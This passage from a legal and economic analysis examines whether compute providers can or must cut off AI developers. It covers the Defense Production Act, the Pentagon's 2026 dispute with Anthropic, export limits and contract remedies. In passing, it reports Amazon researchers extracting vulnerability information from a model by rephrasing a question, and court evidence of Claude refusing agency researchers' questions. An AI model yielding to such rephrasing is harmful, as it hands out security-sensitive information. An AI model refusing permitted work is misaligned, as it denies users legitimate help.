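A rated order for a developer's model could therefore extend to the developer's compute provider. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips and the Pentagon places a rated order for work that needs 5,000 of them. The developer would pass the rating on to its provider, which would have to keep those 5,000 chips running. The provider could still switch off the other 95,000 if its contract with the developer allowed, because a customer may not use a rating to obtain more than the rated work requires.

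The provider can't charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one. Wilfully refusing a rated order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, but the government can also ask a court for an injunction. The Commerce Department's rules allow or require the provider to refuse an order in a few situations.

| Situation | What the supplier does | How it might arise with compute |
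|---|---|---|
| It can't deliver by the date requested | Must refuse, and offer the earliest date it can meet | The data centre has no free chips, even after the provider displaces ordinary customers |
| Delivery would interfere with rated orders of equal or higher priority that it has already accepted | Must refuse the requested date | Another military customer has the cluster |
| The customer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment | May refuse | The developer won't pay, or won't accept the acceptable use policy |
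| It doesn't supply the item or service | May refuse | The order asks for a kind of chip it doesn't rent out |
| It makes the item or service only for itself and has filled no orders for it in two years | May refuse | A company uses its data centre only for its own models |

The ground about regular terms matters most when a developer has broken a safety term. A provider could argue that its acceptable use policy is a regular term, and that a developer who won't follow it isn't entitled to the service. This argument is fair if the policy is published and binds every customer. It is weaker for a testing clause that the provider negotiated with one developer, as in the opening case, because that clause may not be a "regular" term.

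Section 707 also protects companies from liability for damages that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas (1976), an aircraft maker had delivered about ninety airliners late and blamed military demand during the Vietnam War. An appeals court overturned a verdict against it and held that the protection extended to informal government requests for priority, because the government could have backed them with formal orders. The Supreme Court held in Hercules v. United States (1996) that section 707 gives a company a defence against claims but doesn't require the government to reimburse it if it has to pay anyway.

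Section 707 can hurt developers too. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for a cluster a developer was already using, the provider might have to move the developer off it, and the developer couldn't recover its losses from the provider.

The government has used the Act at least once to make suppliers keep serving a private customer they wanted to drop. In January 2001, the Californian utility PG&E was close to insolvency, and its gas suppliers feared it wouldn't pay them. President Clinton's administration ordered them to keep selling, and President Bush extended the order into early February. But the order relied partly on provisions specific to energy, so it is only a limited precedent for a similar order about compute.

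The government could probably make a provider supply a developer with compute that military work needs, provided the developer pays and accepts the provider's ordinary terms. An order to keep a consumer chatbot online would be much harder to justify. The government would have to explain how the chatbot promotes national defence, and the Act restricts the government's power to control general distribution in the civilian market.

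The Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done repeatedly. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that President Trump used the Act in October 2026 to put $150 million into fuel production. According to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), he relied on the power to make purchases and give financial support. That power and the power to issue priority orders have shared an expiry date in the past, so the October decision suggests priority orders are still available.

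Other governments have narrower powers of this kind. The EU's Chips Act lets the European Commission impose priority orders on certain chip factories during a declared shortage, but this power covers making chips, not renting them out. British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, including ones that requisition property, but these lapse after thirty days unless ministers renew them. A dispute between one provider and one developer would be unlikely to qualify as an emergency unless a service the public depended on was about to fail.

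### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, an AI developer. It had asked the company to let the military use its Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February and gave it three days to drop the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might use the Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

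The two threats were hard to reconcile. The court later remarked that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

Hegseth never used the Act, so no court decided whether it would have worked. Anthropic would have struggled to argue that he was demanding a product it didn't make, because the court found that the two restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. It could have argued that the restrictions were among its regular terms of sale, since its policy for military users had always contained them. The government would have answered that any supplier could then escape the Act by writing inconvenient terms into its contracts. A compute provider would face the same answer if it relied on a safety term to refuse a rated order.

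### The supply-chain-risk dispute

Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then posted on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Gold's CNN report, *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label*.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, so Hegseth's post, read literally, would have stopped them from renting compute to Anthropic. Losing that compute would have threatened the whole company, whereas the military agreement it stood to lose was worth at most $200 million over two years.

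The formal designation in early March was much narrower. Hegseth used two statutes that let the Pentagon keep a risky supplier's products out of military procurement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon's letter barred contractors only from using Claude as a direct part of their military contracts. Microsoft told CNN that its lawyers had studied the designation and agreed, and that it would keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon and working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Google and Amazon took the same position, according to Republic World's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft Back Anthropic AI for Civilian Use Despite Pentagon Ban*.

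These companies were mainly talking about selling Claude, not about renting chips to Anthropic. Still, it would be odd if a company could lawfully sell Claude to a bank but not run the machines Claude needs. The designation restricts where Anthropic's products may be used and contains nothing about what Anthropic may buy. SpaceX, another large military contractor, evidently saw no obstacle, since it agreed in May to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

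Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. On 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's directive, including its ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The government appealed a week later, according to a brief by TechNet (2026) and other trade associations.

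Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic's financial losses could count as irreparable, because it might be unable to recover them from the government if it won. But they wouldn't make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). A developer that sues its compute provider can normally claim damages, so its financial losses are less likely to count as irreparable, but it doesn't have to overcome a court's deference to the military.

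The Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk but still needed a transition period. Anthropic pointed out that the department required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use the model, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

#### The August ruling

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August, almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government's views on AI, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and it had abandoned the memorandum's main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to models the military was using.

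Lin also held that Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic, a ban she called a "secondary boycott". This part of the ruling matters most for compute supply, because the ban was the only measure in the dispute that could have cut Anthropic off from its chips. She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

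The Pentagon didn't change its position. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic was "back on the right side". The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with the company, posted that it was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Michael was right about the law, because Lin's ruling covered only one of the two statutes.

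#### The September ruling and the request for a rehearing

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in the California case refers to the risk that an "adversary" will interfere with a military system, while the one in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The Act covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product.

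Anthropic argued that "manipulate", coming after those words, must involve bad intent. The majority disagreed, holding it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could limit what it did. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Judge Lin had found the same refusals unremarkable because that agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

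Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with deliberate, deceptive acts of subversion. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce contract terms the Pentagon considers too restrictive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism, though CCIA is a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

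Her warning also applies to compute providers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk by saying it will shut off a service unless the government pays its bills. A provider that hosts a model for the military and keeps a right to suspend the developer over a safety breach could also disrupt a system the Pentagon relies on. The court did not hold that such a right is enough for a designation. But a provider that wants military customers now has some reason to give up the right, or to promise the military separate notice before using it.

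After the decision, a contractor has to exclude Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer directs it to in writing, according to Mondaq. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October that Lin's permanent injunction remained in place and that there had been no further action in California.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by late November.

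### The June export restriction

A government can also stop a model from being offered without restricting the computers it runs on. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic withdrew the models from American users too, probably because it couldn't reliably tell them from foreign users at short notice.

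In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) describes media reports that Amazon prompted the restriction. Amazon's researchers had reportedly got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and the company told the White House. Some reports said Amazon had told Anthropic first. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that rival models would reveal the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code.

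Commerce seems to have lifted the restriction within about three weeks, because Axios published an account on 3 July of how Anthropic's models had been revived. The exact date and any conditions are less clear.

If the reports are right, Amazon helped to get two models withdrawn without suspending any service or proving a breach. It also kept Anthropic as a customer, along with Anthropic's spending commitments. Reporting a concern to the government is therefore a serious alternative to cutting off service, especially for a provider whose contract doesn't clearly allow a cutoff. The developer loses the protections it negotiated, such as a cure period, because the government isn't a party to the contract. The developer also has reason to worry about the provider's motives if the two compete, as Amazon and Anthropic do. The government at least has to decide for itself whether the danger is real,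 although in June it published little about how it decided.

### European, British and Californian powers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop, sell or use AI, but none on a company merely for renting out compute. The Act does cover the developer in the opening case, because anyone who offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate it and reduce any systemic risks. If that developer skipped its tests, it might have broken the Act as well as its contract.

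The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can request that the developer comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An older EU regulation on product safety, which also applies to AI systems, lets authorities give orders to the companies that host them. If there is no other effective way to remove a serious risk, an authority can order changes to a website or app. If the company responsible for the website or app doesn't obey, the authority can require online service companies to restrict access to it. An authority could therefore order a cloud company to block a dangerous chatbot it hosts, but the company could keep renting chips to the developer for other work.

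Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court for a service restriction order against a company that supplies an "ancillary service" to a website or app that breaks the Act. The order can require the supplier to end an existing contract. The Act's examples of ancillary services include payment services, search engines and advertising, but the definition covers anything that directly or indirectly facilitates the website or app, which seems broad enough to include compute.

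The court must be satisfied that the order is proportionate and appropriate to prevent harm to people in the UK. It must also limit the order's effects to UK users as far as possible, which is difficult with compute because a cluster in Texas may be serving users in forty countries. A judge would probably prefer an access restriction order, which makes internet providers or app stores block the service in the UK. In any case, the Act deals mostly with illegal content and material harmful to children, so skipping a safety test wouldn't breach it. As passed in 2023, it covers AI chatbots only in some circumstances, such as when they search the web or let users share what they generate.

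California came closest to requiring compute providers to have a shutdown power. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have required operators of computing clusters to identify large customers and be able to promptly shut down all the resources those customers were using to train or run models.

The bill applied to clusters that could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at the precision commonly used for training, or fewer at lower precision. Colossus 1 has more than twice as many chips, so it would probably have qualified.

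SB 1047 would have required compute providers to be able to shut a customer down, but it didn't say when they had to do so. A provider would still have needed a ground in its contract or a court order. The requirement could have been useful anyway, because a court order to stop a dangerous model achieves little if the provider takes days to find the machines running it. Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, the frontier AI law he signed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure by developers and doesn't require compute providers to be able to shut anyone down.

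Federal proposals on compute providers have focused on foreign customers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on customer identification also included "special measures", which would have let the department order American cloud companies to restrict a foreign customer, or every customer in a foreign country, over malicious cyber activity. Fist notes that a restriction would have lapsed after 365 days unless the department extended it, and that providers would have had 180 days to comply. That delay would make such an order of little use against a model that is already dangerous.

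In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department clearer authority to control foreign access to advanced chips over the internet, but it doesn't appear to have become law. Even without the act, the department's November export rule covers some of the same access. No federal bill from 2026 appears to require a provider to cut off an American developer for breaking a safety rule.

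### When an order excuses the provider

A provider that stops service because of a government order would normally rely first on the contract's force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing. These clauses usually mention government action and commonly require prompt notice and reasonable efforts to limit the disruption. Many let either side end the contract if the disruption lasts several months.

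In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that reasonable efforts don't include accepting something different from what the contract promised. A shipowner had refused payment in euros when American sanctions made payment in dollars difficult. A provider could similarly refuse a developer's offer to move to a different kind of service that the order didn't forbid.

If the contract has no such clause, the general law still excuses a provider from doing what a binding order forbids. American courts ask whether the order made performance impracticable, and whether the parties had assumed that no such order would be made. English courts won't enforce a promise to do something that is illegal in the country where the contract requires it to be done. They are less willing to excuse the provider when the order comes from a third country, such as the provider's home state. An American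 company that rents out a data centre in Norway under an English-law contract would therefore want a clause that mentions American orders.

A government order excuses a provider from its contract only as far as the order extends. If a regulator bans one model, the provider may stop running that model but must keep supplying the rest of the cluster. Amazon, Google and Microsoft took this approach in March when they read the designation narrowly. If one of them had cut off Anthropic's compute because of Hegseth's post on X, Anthropic could have sued for breach of contract and argued that the post went beyond the statute and so wasn't an order anyone had to obey.

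A provider also usually can't rely on an order that it brought about through its own fault. Giving the government accurate information about a danger probably isn't fault, particularly if the provider has also told the developer. A provider that exaggerated the danger because it wanted its chips back would find it much harder to rely on the order.

The length of the order also matters, because a short ban normally suspends a contract without ending it. In *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick, Kerr* (1918), a British minister had ordered builders to stop work on a reservoir during the First World War. Nobody knew how long the interruption would last, and the House of Lords held that it had ended the contract. In *National Carriers v Panalpina* (1981), a council had closed the only road to a warehouse for twenty months. The tenant still had to pay rent, because the closure took up only part of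 a ten-year lease. A three-week ban, like the one in June, would be far too short to end a five-year compute contract.

A developer may have to keep paying for compute while a government order is in force, depending on whether the order restricts the provider or the developer. Suppose the developer rents a cluster for $120 million a year and the order lasts ninety days. If the order forbids the provider to supply the cluster, the developer normally owes nothing for those days, unless the contract says otherwise. If the order forbids the developer to offer its model, the provider can still supply the machines, and the developer probably owes about $30 million for that period. It could use the chips for other work, but a smaller developer with a single product may have nothing else to run on them.

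### If a court later strikes the order down

A provider that obeyed an invalid order is usually safe. Section 707 says so explicitly for orders under the Defense Production Act. The American statute behind most economic sanctions also protects people who rely on it in good faith. For leased equipment, such as the chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom, the commercial code that most states have adopted excuses a supplier that complied in good faith with a government order "whether or not" the order later proves invalid. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law, takes the same view of contracts generally. But it adds that the supplier must have made a good-faith effort, where appropriate, to avoid the order. A provider that welcomed the order and never asked whether it applied might therefore lose its protection. (Contracts can also require providers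 to contest doubtful orders.)

Once a court has struck the order down, a provider whose duties were only suspended has to resume service, but it may have rented the chips to someone else by then. The developer has little ground for complaint if the provider rented them out for a few months while the order was in force. But a provider that signed a three-year contract with the new customer in the first week will struggle to blame the government for its inability to serve the developer after the order is struck down. Under English law, a contract that the order had already ended doesn't revive, so the developer would have to negotiate a new one, perhaps at a much higher price.

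The developer usually bears the losses it suffers while an invalid order is in force. It can't recover them from a provider that was entitled to obey, and it may not be able to recover them from the government either, as the D.C. Circuit recognised in April. A quick injunction against the government is therefore worth much more to a developer facing a doubtful order than winning the case later. Anthropic obtained one in California 27 days after Hegseth's post. During that time, its cloud providers could have switched off every chip they rented to it if they had taken the post literally.

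## Do exit rights strengthen or weaken enforcement?

A provider's right to stop serving a developer helps enforce a safety term only if the provider is more likely to drop a developer that breaks the term than one that follows it. When compute is scarce, a provider can profit from dropping almost any customer, so a developer may lose its cluster even if it completes every required safety test. The provider will probably overlook a breach when compute is plentiful, because it needs the income.

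### Why gatekeepers often do nothing

Legal scholars call a company in the provider's position a gatekeeper, because it can prevent someone else's wrongdoing by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold such third parties liable for cooperating with the wrongdoer. An accountant who signs a client's false accounts is a typical example.

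Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability makes sense when ordinary penalties can't deter the wrongdoer and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer would like to go elsewhere, and the law must be able to make it detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

Compute providers meet these conditions only in part. A fine may not deter a developer that expects to earn far more by releasing its model early. But a provider can't reliably stop a developer that has other suppliers, and it can't easily detect a skipped test.

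Gatekeepers often do nothing because the wrongdoer is also their customer. Kraakman compared some gatekeepers to bouncers, who turn people away at the door, and others to chaperones, who watch over a continuing relationship. A provider acts as a bouncer when it decides whether to accept a developer, and as a chaperone for the five years after that. As a chaperone, it can learn more about the developer, but by then it depends on the developer's payments.

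### A model of the threat

Suppose the developer in the opening case pays $120 million a year for its cluster and has four years left on the contract. Finishing the tests would delay its model by three months and cost it $50 million in profit, so it gains $50 million by skipping them. It will finish the tests if:

chance of detection × chance of withdrawal × loss from interruption > gain from breach

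A provider that has found the breach will withdraw if:

avoided liability + resale value of the capacity > lost revenue + legal risk + fall in the value of its shares in the developer

The table applies both conditions to a scarce and a slack compute market. All numbers are illustrative, and the sums are in millions of dollars over the four remaining years.

| | Scarce market | Slack market |
|---|---|---|
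| **Provider** | | |
| Avoided liability | 0 | 0 |
| Resale value | 680 | 252 |
| Lost revenue | 480 | 480 |
| Legal risk | 30 | 30 |
| Fall in shareholding | 30 | 5 |
| Net gain from withdrawing | 140 | −263 |
| **Developer** | | |
| Chance of detection | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of withdrawal after detection | 80% | 10% |
| Loss from interruption | 600 | 100 |
| Expected penalty | 144 | 3 |
| Gain from breach | 50 | 50 |
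| Decision | Finishes the tests | Skips them |

In the scarce market, another customer immediately rents the machines for $170 million a year. In the slack market, they sit idle for six months and then earn $72 million a year. The provider thinks it has a 25% chance of losing in court and paying damages, which the contract caps at $120 million. It owns 5% of the developer, so it bears 5% of the developer's loss. The developer can only guess at the provider's costs, so it can't be certain whether the provider will withdraw. It puts the chance at 80% in the scarce market and 10% in the slack market.

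Scarcity strengthens the threat because the provider loses little money by withdrawing, while the developer may need a year to find another cluster. In the slack market, the threat isn't credible in the economic sense, because the provider would lose $263 million by carrying it out. A developer that knows this will release the untested model.

A provider that serves many developers might accept that loss once so that the other developers take its terms seriously. But $263 million is a lot to lose for a reputation for strictness, and in a slack market that reputation would also drive customers to more lenient competitors.

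SpaceX described something like the scarce market in its June letter to the SEC. The capacity would be easy to resell, it argued, because of "the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", according to Cape Fear Advisors. It also gave this flexibility as a reason for negotiating the termination clause. (The SEC has since released its correspondence with the company, as Usvyatsky and McKenna report in their newsletter.)

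SpaceX was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic, so it had a reason to make resale sound easy. Even a short gap between customers would be expensive. If 24 months of the contracts remained at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, and the machines stood idle for two of them, SpaceX would lose about $6.2 billion. New customers would have to pay about 9% more than Anthropic for the other 22 months to make that up.

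The 90-day notice period helps SpaceX avoid a gap in revenue, because Anthropic keeps paying while SpaceX looks for a replacement customer. But it also gives Anthropic time to move, so a long notice period makes withdrawal cheaper for the provider and less disruptive for the developer.

### When compliance doesn't protect the developer

In the scarce market, a developer may lose its cluster even if it keeps its promise, contrary to the model's assumption so far. If the provider left without any breach by the developer and paid the full $120 million in damages, it would still gain $50 million. If it had a right to terminate for convenience, it would owe no damages and gain $170 million.

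A developer that expects this will compare its chance of losing the cluster after a breach with its chance of losing it anyway. It will finish the tests if:

chance of detection × (chance of withdrawal after a detected breach − chance of withdrawal without one) × loss from interruption > gain from breach

Suppose the developer thinks it has a 60% chance of losing the cluster even if it behaves perfectly, and that a detected breach raises the chance to 80%. The expected penalty for skipping the tests then falls from $144 million to $36 million (30% × 20% × $600 million). The developer skips the tests, although the provider is as willing as before to punish it.

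A broad exit right can therefore weaken enforcement even as it gives the provider more power. With these numbers, a detected breach must raise the chance of withdrawal by at least 28 percentage points for the developer to comply.

In a related problem that economists call hold-up, one party makes an investment that would be worth much less with anyone else, and the other then threatens to leave unless it gets better terms. A developer may write its software for one provider's chips and turn down capacity elsewhere. It would then pay almost $600 million extra to avoid losing the cluster.

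In a post reproduced in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk wrote that SpaceX's deal with Anthropic might end or might be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price. He also promised that SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

A developer can't safely invest based on a post on X, because the provider could probably ignore the post without paying anything. The fixed periods Anthropic later obtained in its contracts are more credible because SpaceX would be liable for breaking them. A provider that gives up part of its exit right can persuade a developer to build around its chips, and the developer may pay more for that security.

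A provider can also use a genuine breach to get more money from the developer. In the scarce market, the provider gains $140 million by withdrawing and the developer loses $600 million, so both would do better if the developer paid any sum between those figures and kept its cluster. At the midpoint of $370 million, the expected penalty would be about $89 million, enough to deter the breach if complying would have protected the developer's access to the cluster. But if the developer had already breached, the provider would receive the payment and the half-tested model would stay online.

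Outsiders might never hear about a private payment that lets a developer keep an untested model online. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) studies companies that inspect their business partners and punish violations, in effect doing some of a regulator's work. Van Loo thinks this can help regulators that are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed system would create "unaccountable authority". Such a payment would be a good example of that authority.

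### Shareholders and rivals

Some cloud providers have much more at stake in an AI developer than the income from renting it chips. Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic and also sell its models, according to Reuters. In 2025, customers bought about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's services through the two companies' cloud marketplaces. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid them about $351 million in fees on those sales, or 16 cents per dollar. A provider that cut Anthropic off could lose some of those fees as well as its rental income.

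Owning shares in a developer can give a provider a stronger reason to be patient. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion in September. If a cut-off reduced its value by 10% from that level, a provider with a 5% stake would lose $10 billion, nearly as much as the minimum Amazon is due from Anthropic in an average year.

A large shareholding therefore discourages both opportunistic exit and honest enforcement. It also gives the provider a share of the profit from an early release. The provider's best response to a breach may be private pressure, because it benefits if the developer fixes the problem without losing customers. Private pressure would work well for a breach the developer can easily fix, but much less well if the developer expects the provider never to go further.

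A provider that builds competing models has the opposite incentive. According to the prospectus that Willison quotes, SpaceX has trained its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II while renting capacity there to Anthropic. By taking machines back, SpaceX could get chips for its own model and set back a competitor.

A provider that competes with the developer is more willing to withdraw after a breach, but also more willing to withdraw without one. Suppose the provider in the model would earn an extra $100 million if the developer fell behind. In the slack market, it would still lose $163 million by withdrawing, so its threat to withdraw wouldn't be credible. In the scarce market, it would gain $240 million by withdrawing after a breach, and $150 million by withdrawing without one and paying the capped damages.

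Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and also compete with it. These two incentives partly cancel out, but outsiders can't tell which is stronger, and the balance between them may change if a provider sells its shares or its own models improve.

### Several providers

Now suppose the developer rents equal amounts of capacity from four providers in the scarce market. If one withdraws, the developer can move its most urgent work to the other three, so it might lose $100 million instead of $600 million. With the original 30% chance of detection and 80% chance of withdrawal, the expected penalty is $24 million, so the developer skips the tests.

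The threat would be stronger if all four providers acted on the same evidence. If each independently had an 80% chance of withdrawing, there would be about a 41% chance that all four would leave. The expected penalty would be at least $74 million, even if the developer lost nothing when only some of them left.

That calculation is probably too optimistic. If the developer made its promise about tests to only one provider, breaking it doesn't breach the contracts with the other three, which may have no right to leave or may have to wait out a notice period. Each provider would also prefer that another enforce, since the one that withdraws bears the legal risk while all of them benefit if the developer becomes more careful. Once three have left, the fourth can charge a very high price for staying.

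Having several providers also protects a developer that has done nothing wrong. A provider can't demand $600 million for staying if the developer would lose only $100 million without it. Spreading compute over several companies therefore reduces the pressure a provider can apply, whether honest or opportunistic, and a rule that made a developer depend on one provider would increase it.

### The cost of pausing

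A developer's decision also depends on what it would pay for machines it isn't using. Suppose that finishing the tests needs only a few chips, so most of the cluster would be idle during the three-month delay. If the developer paid for capacity by the day, it could save $30 million by returning the idle machines. If the delay also cost it $50 million in profit, its net loss would be $20 million. Under take-or-pay, it would save nothing by returning them, so it would be $50 million better off if it skipped the tests.

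Whether a developer can make up for a pause depends on how often the provider measures its minimum spend. A developer that has promised to spend a certain amount over ten years can make up for a three-month pause later, but one that has promised a certain amount each month can't. A developer may also have other work for the chips, such as research, in which case pausing the release of one model would waste much less capacity.

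Large compute commitments can make a pause hard to afford even when the developer could eventually use all the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals by stated value will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver all the capacity. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic therefore needs its sales to grow quickly, and a delayed model could make it harder to pay for capacity it ordered years earlier.

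Take-or-pay contracts make it expensive for a developer to leave a strict provider for a lenient one, so the provider keeps some influence over the developer's behaviour. But a developer that suspects a provider will invent new safety demands has good reason to refuse the minimum payment these contracts require, or to insist that the tests be fixed in advance.

The provider's choice depends on who pays after a termination for breach. In the slack market, the provider loses $480 million in revenue and recovers only $252 million by renting out the machines again. If the contract made the developer pay the remaining $228 million, the developer's loss would rise by that amount. Withdrawing would then cost the provider about $46 million instead of $263 million, including its 5% share of the developer's larger loss. Such a clause would make enforcement much more credible, provided the developer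 could still pay after losing its cluster.

### Liability for serving a known violator

The model so far includes no liability that a provider could avoid by withdrawing. If a court could make the provider pay for harm caused by a developer it knew was breaking safety rules, it might withdraw when it would otherwise have kept serving. In the slack market, it would do so only if the expected liability it avoided were at least $263 million. A 10% chance of paying $3 billion, for example, would be enough, because the expected liability would be $300 million.

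American courts have been reluctant to impose this kind of liability. In Twitter v. Taamneh, the Supreme Court of the United States (2023) unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the terrorist group ISIS by failing to remove its supporters from their platforms. Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub had brought the claim. The Court held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the companies had treated ISIS much like their billions of other users.

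The Court also said that the relatives had identified no duty requiring a communications company to drop customers after discovering they were using its service for illegal ends, but it left open the possibility of such a duty in some situations. It added that a company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold unusually dangerous goods. It cited an older case in which a distributor sent far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation.

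The US Supreme Court went further in copyright law in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who illegally shared music. Over about two years, a company working for them had sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used for copying, and a jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion. On 25 March, the Court held that Cox wasn't liable. A provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, which a copyright owner can show only if the provider encouraged infringement or designed its service for it. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing isn't enough.

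The evidence in Cox fits the model well. Sony noted that Cox had terminated only 32 customers for infringement during the period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying. Cox loses little by dropping a customer who doesn't pay, while an infringer who pays is still profitable. Cox replied that its system of warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. If that is right, a provider may achieve a great deal with small sanctions that it can afford to use. However, a household that loses its internet connection has less money at stake than an AI developer that loses its compute.

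Neither ruling settles what would happen to a compute provider. Cox concerned only copyright and a service sold to the general public, and Justice Jackson stressed in Taamneh that the Court's principles might not apply in other contexts. A provider that negotiates a five-year contract for a dedicated cluster knows its customer far better than Twitter knew its users. It may also earn a fee on each sale of the developer's model. In Taamneh, a claim that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS failed partly because the complaint didn't say how much. A cloud company's records could easily supply that figure.

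Someone suing the provider would still have to connect its service to a particular wrongful act. In the opening case, the developer has broken a promise to test its model, but the model hasn't harmed anyone yet, so there may be no wrong for the provider to have aided. Even if someone later uses the model in a cyberattack, a court might decide that supplying general computing power is too remote from the attack, especially if nobody knows whether the missing tests would have revealed the danger. For now, a provider probably has little reason to fear this kind of claim.

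The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that Cox will also make copyright claims over users' conduct harder to win against AI companies, and notes that Congress could change the rule. Congress had already tried to encourage copyright enforcement by protecting internet companies from liability if they had a reasonable policy for dropping repeat infringers. In a separate opinion in Cox, Justice Sotomayor warned that this protection is now of little use because companies no longer need it. She wrote that under the new rule, a provider could safely take on a customer whom a "more scrupulous" competitor had dropped for piracy.

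Her example also shows why making a single provider liable might not change the developer's behaviour. Suppose liability raises the chance of withdrawal in the slack market from 10% to 80%. The developer can still replace the cluster cheaply, so the expected penalty is 30% × 80% × $100 million, or $24 million, and the developer still skips the tests. If every provider faced the same liability and refused to take the developer on, its loss might rise to $600 million, as in the scarce market, which would make the expected penalty $144 million.

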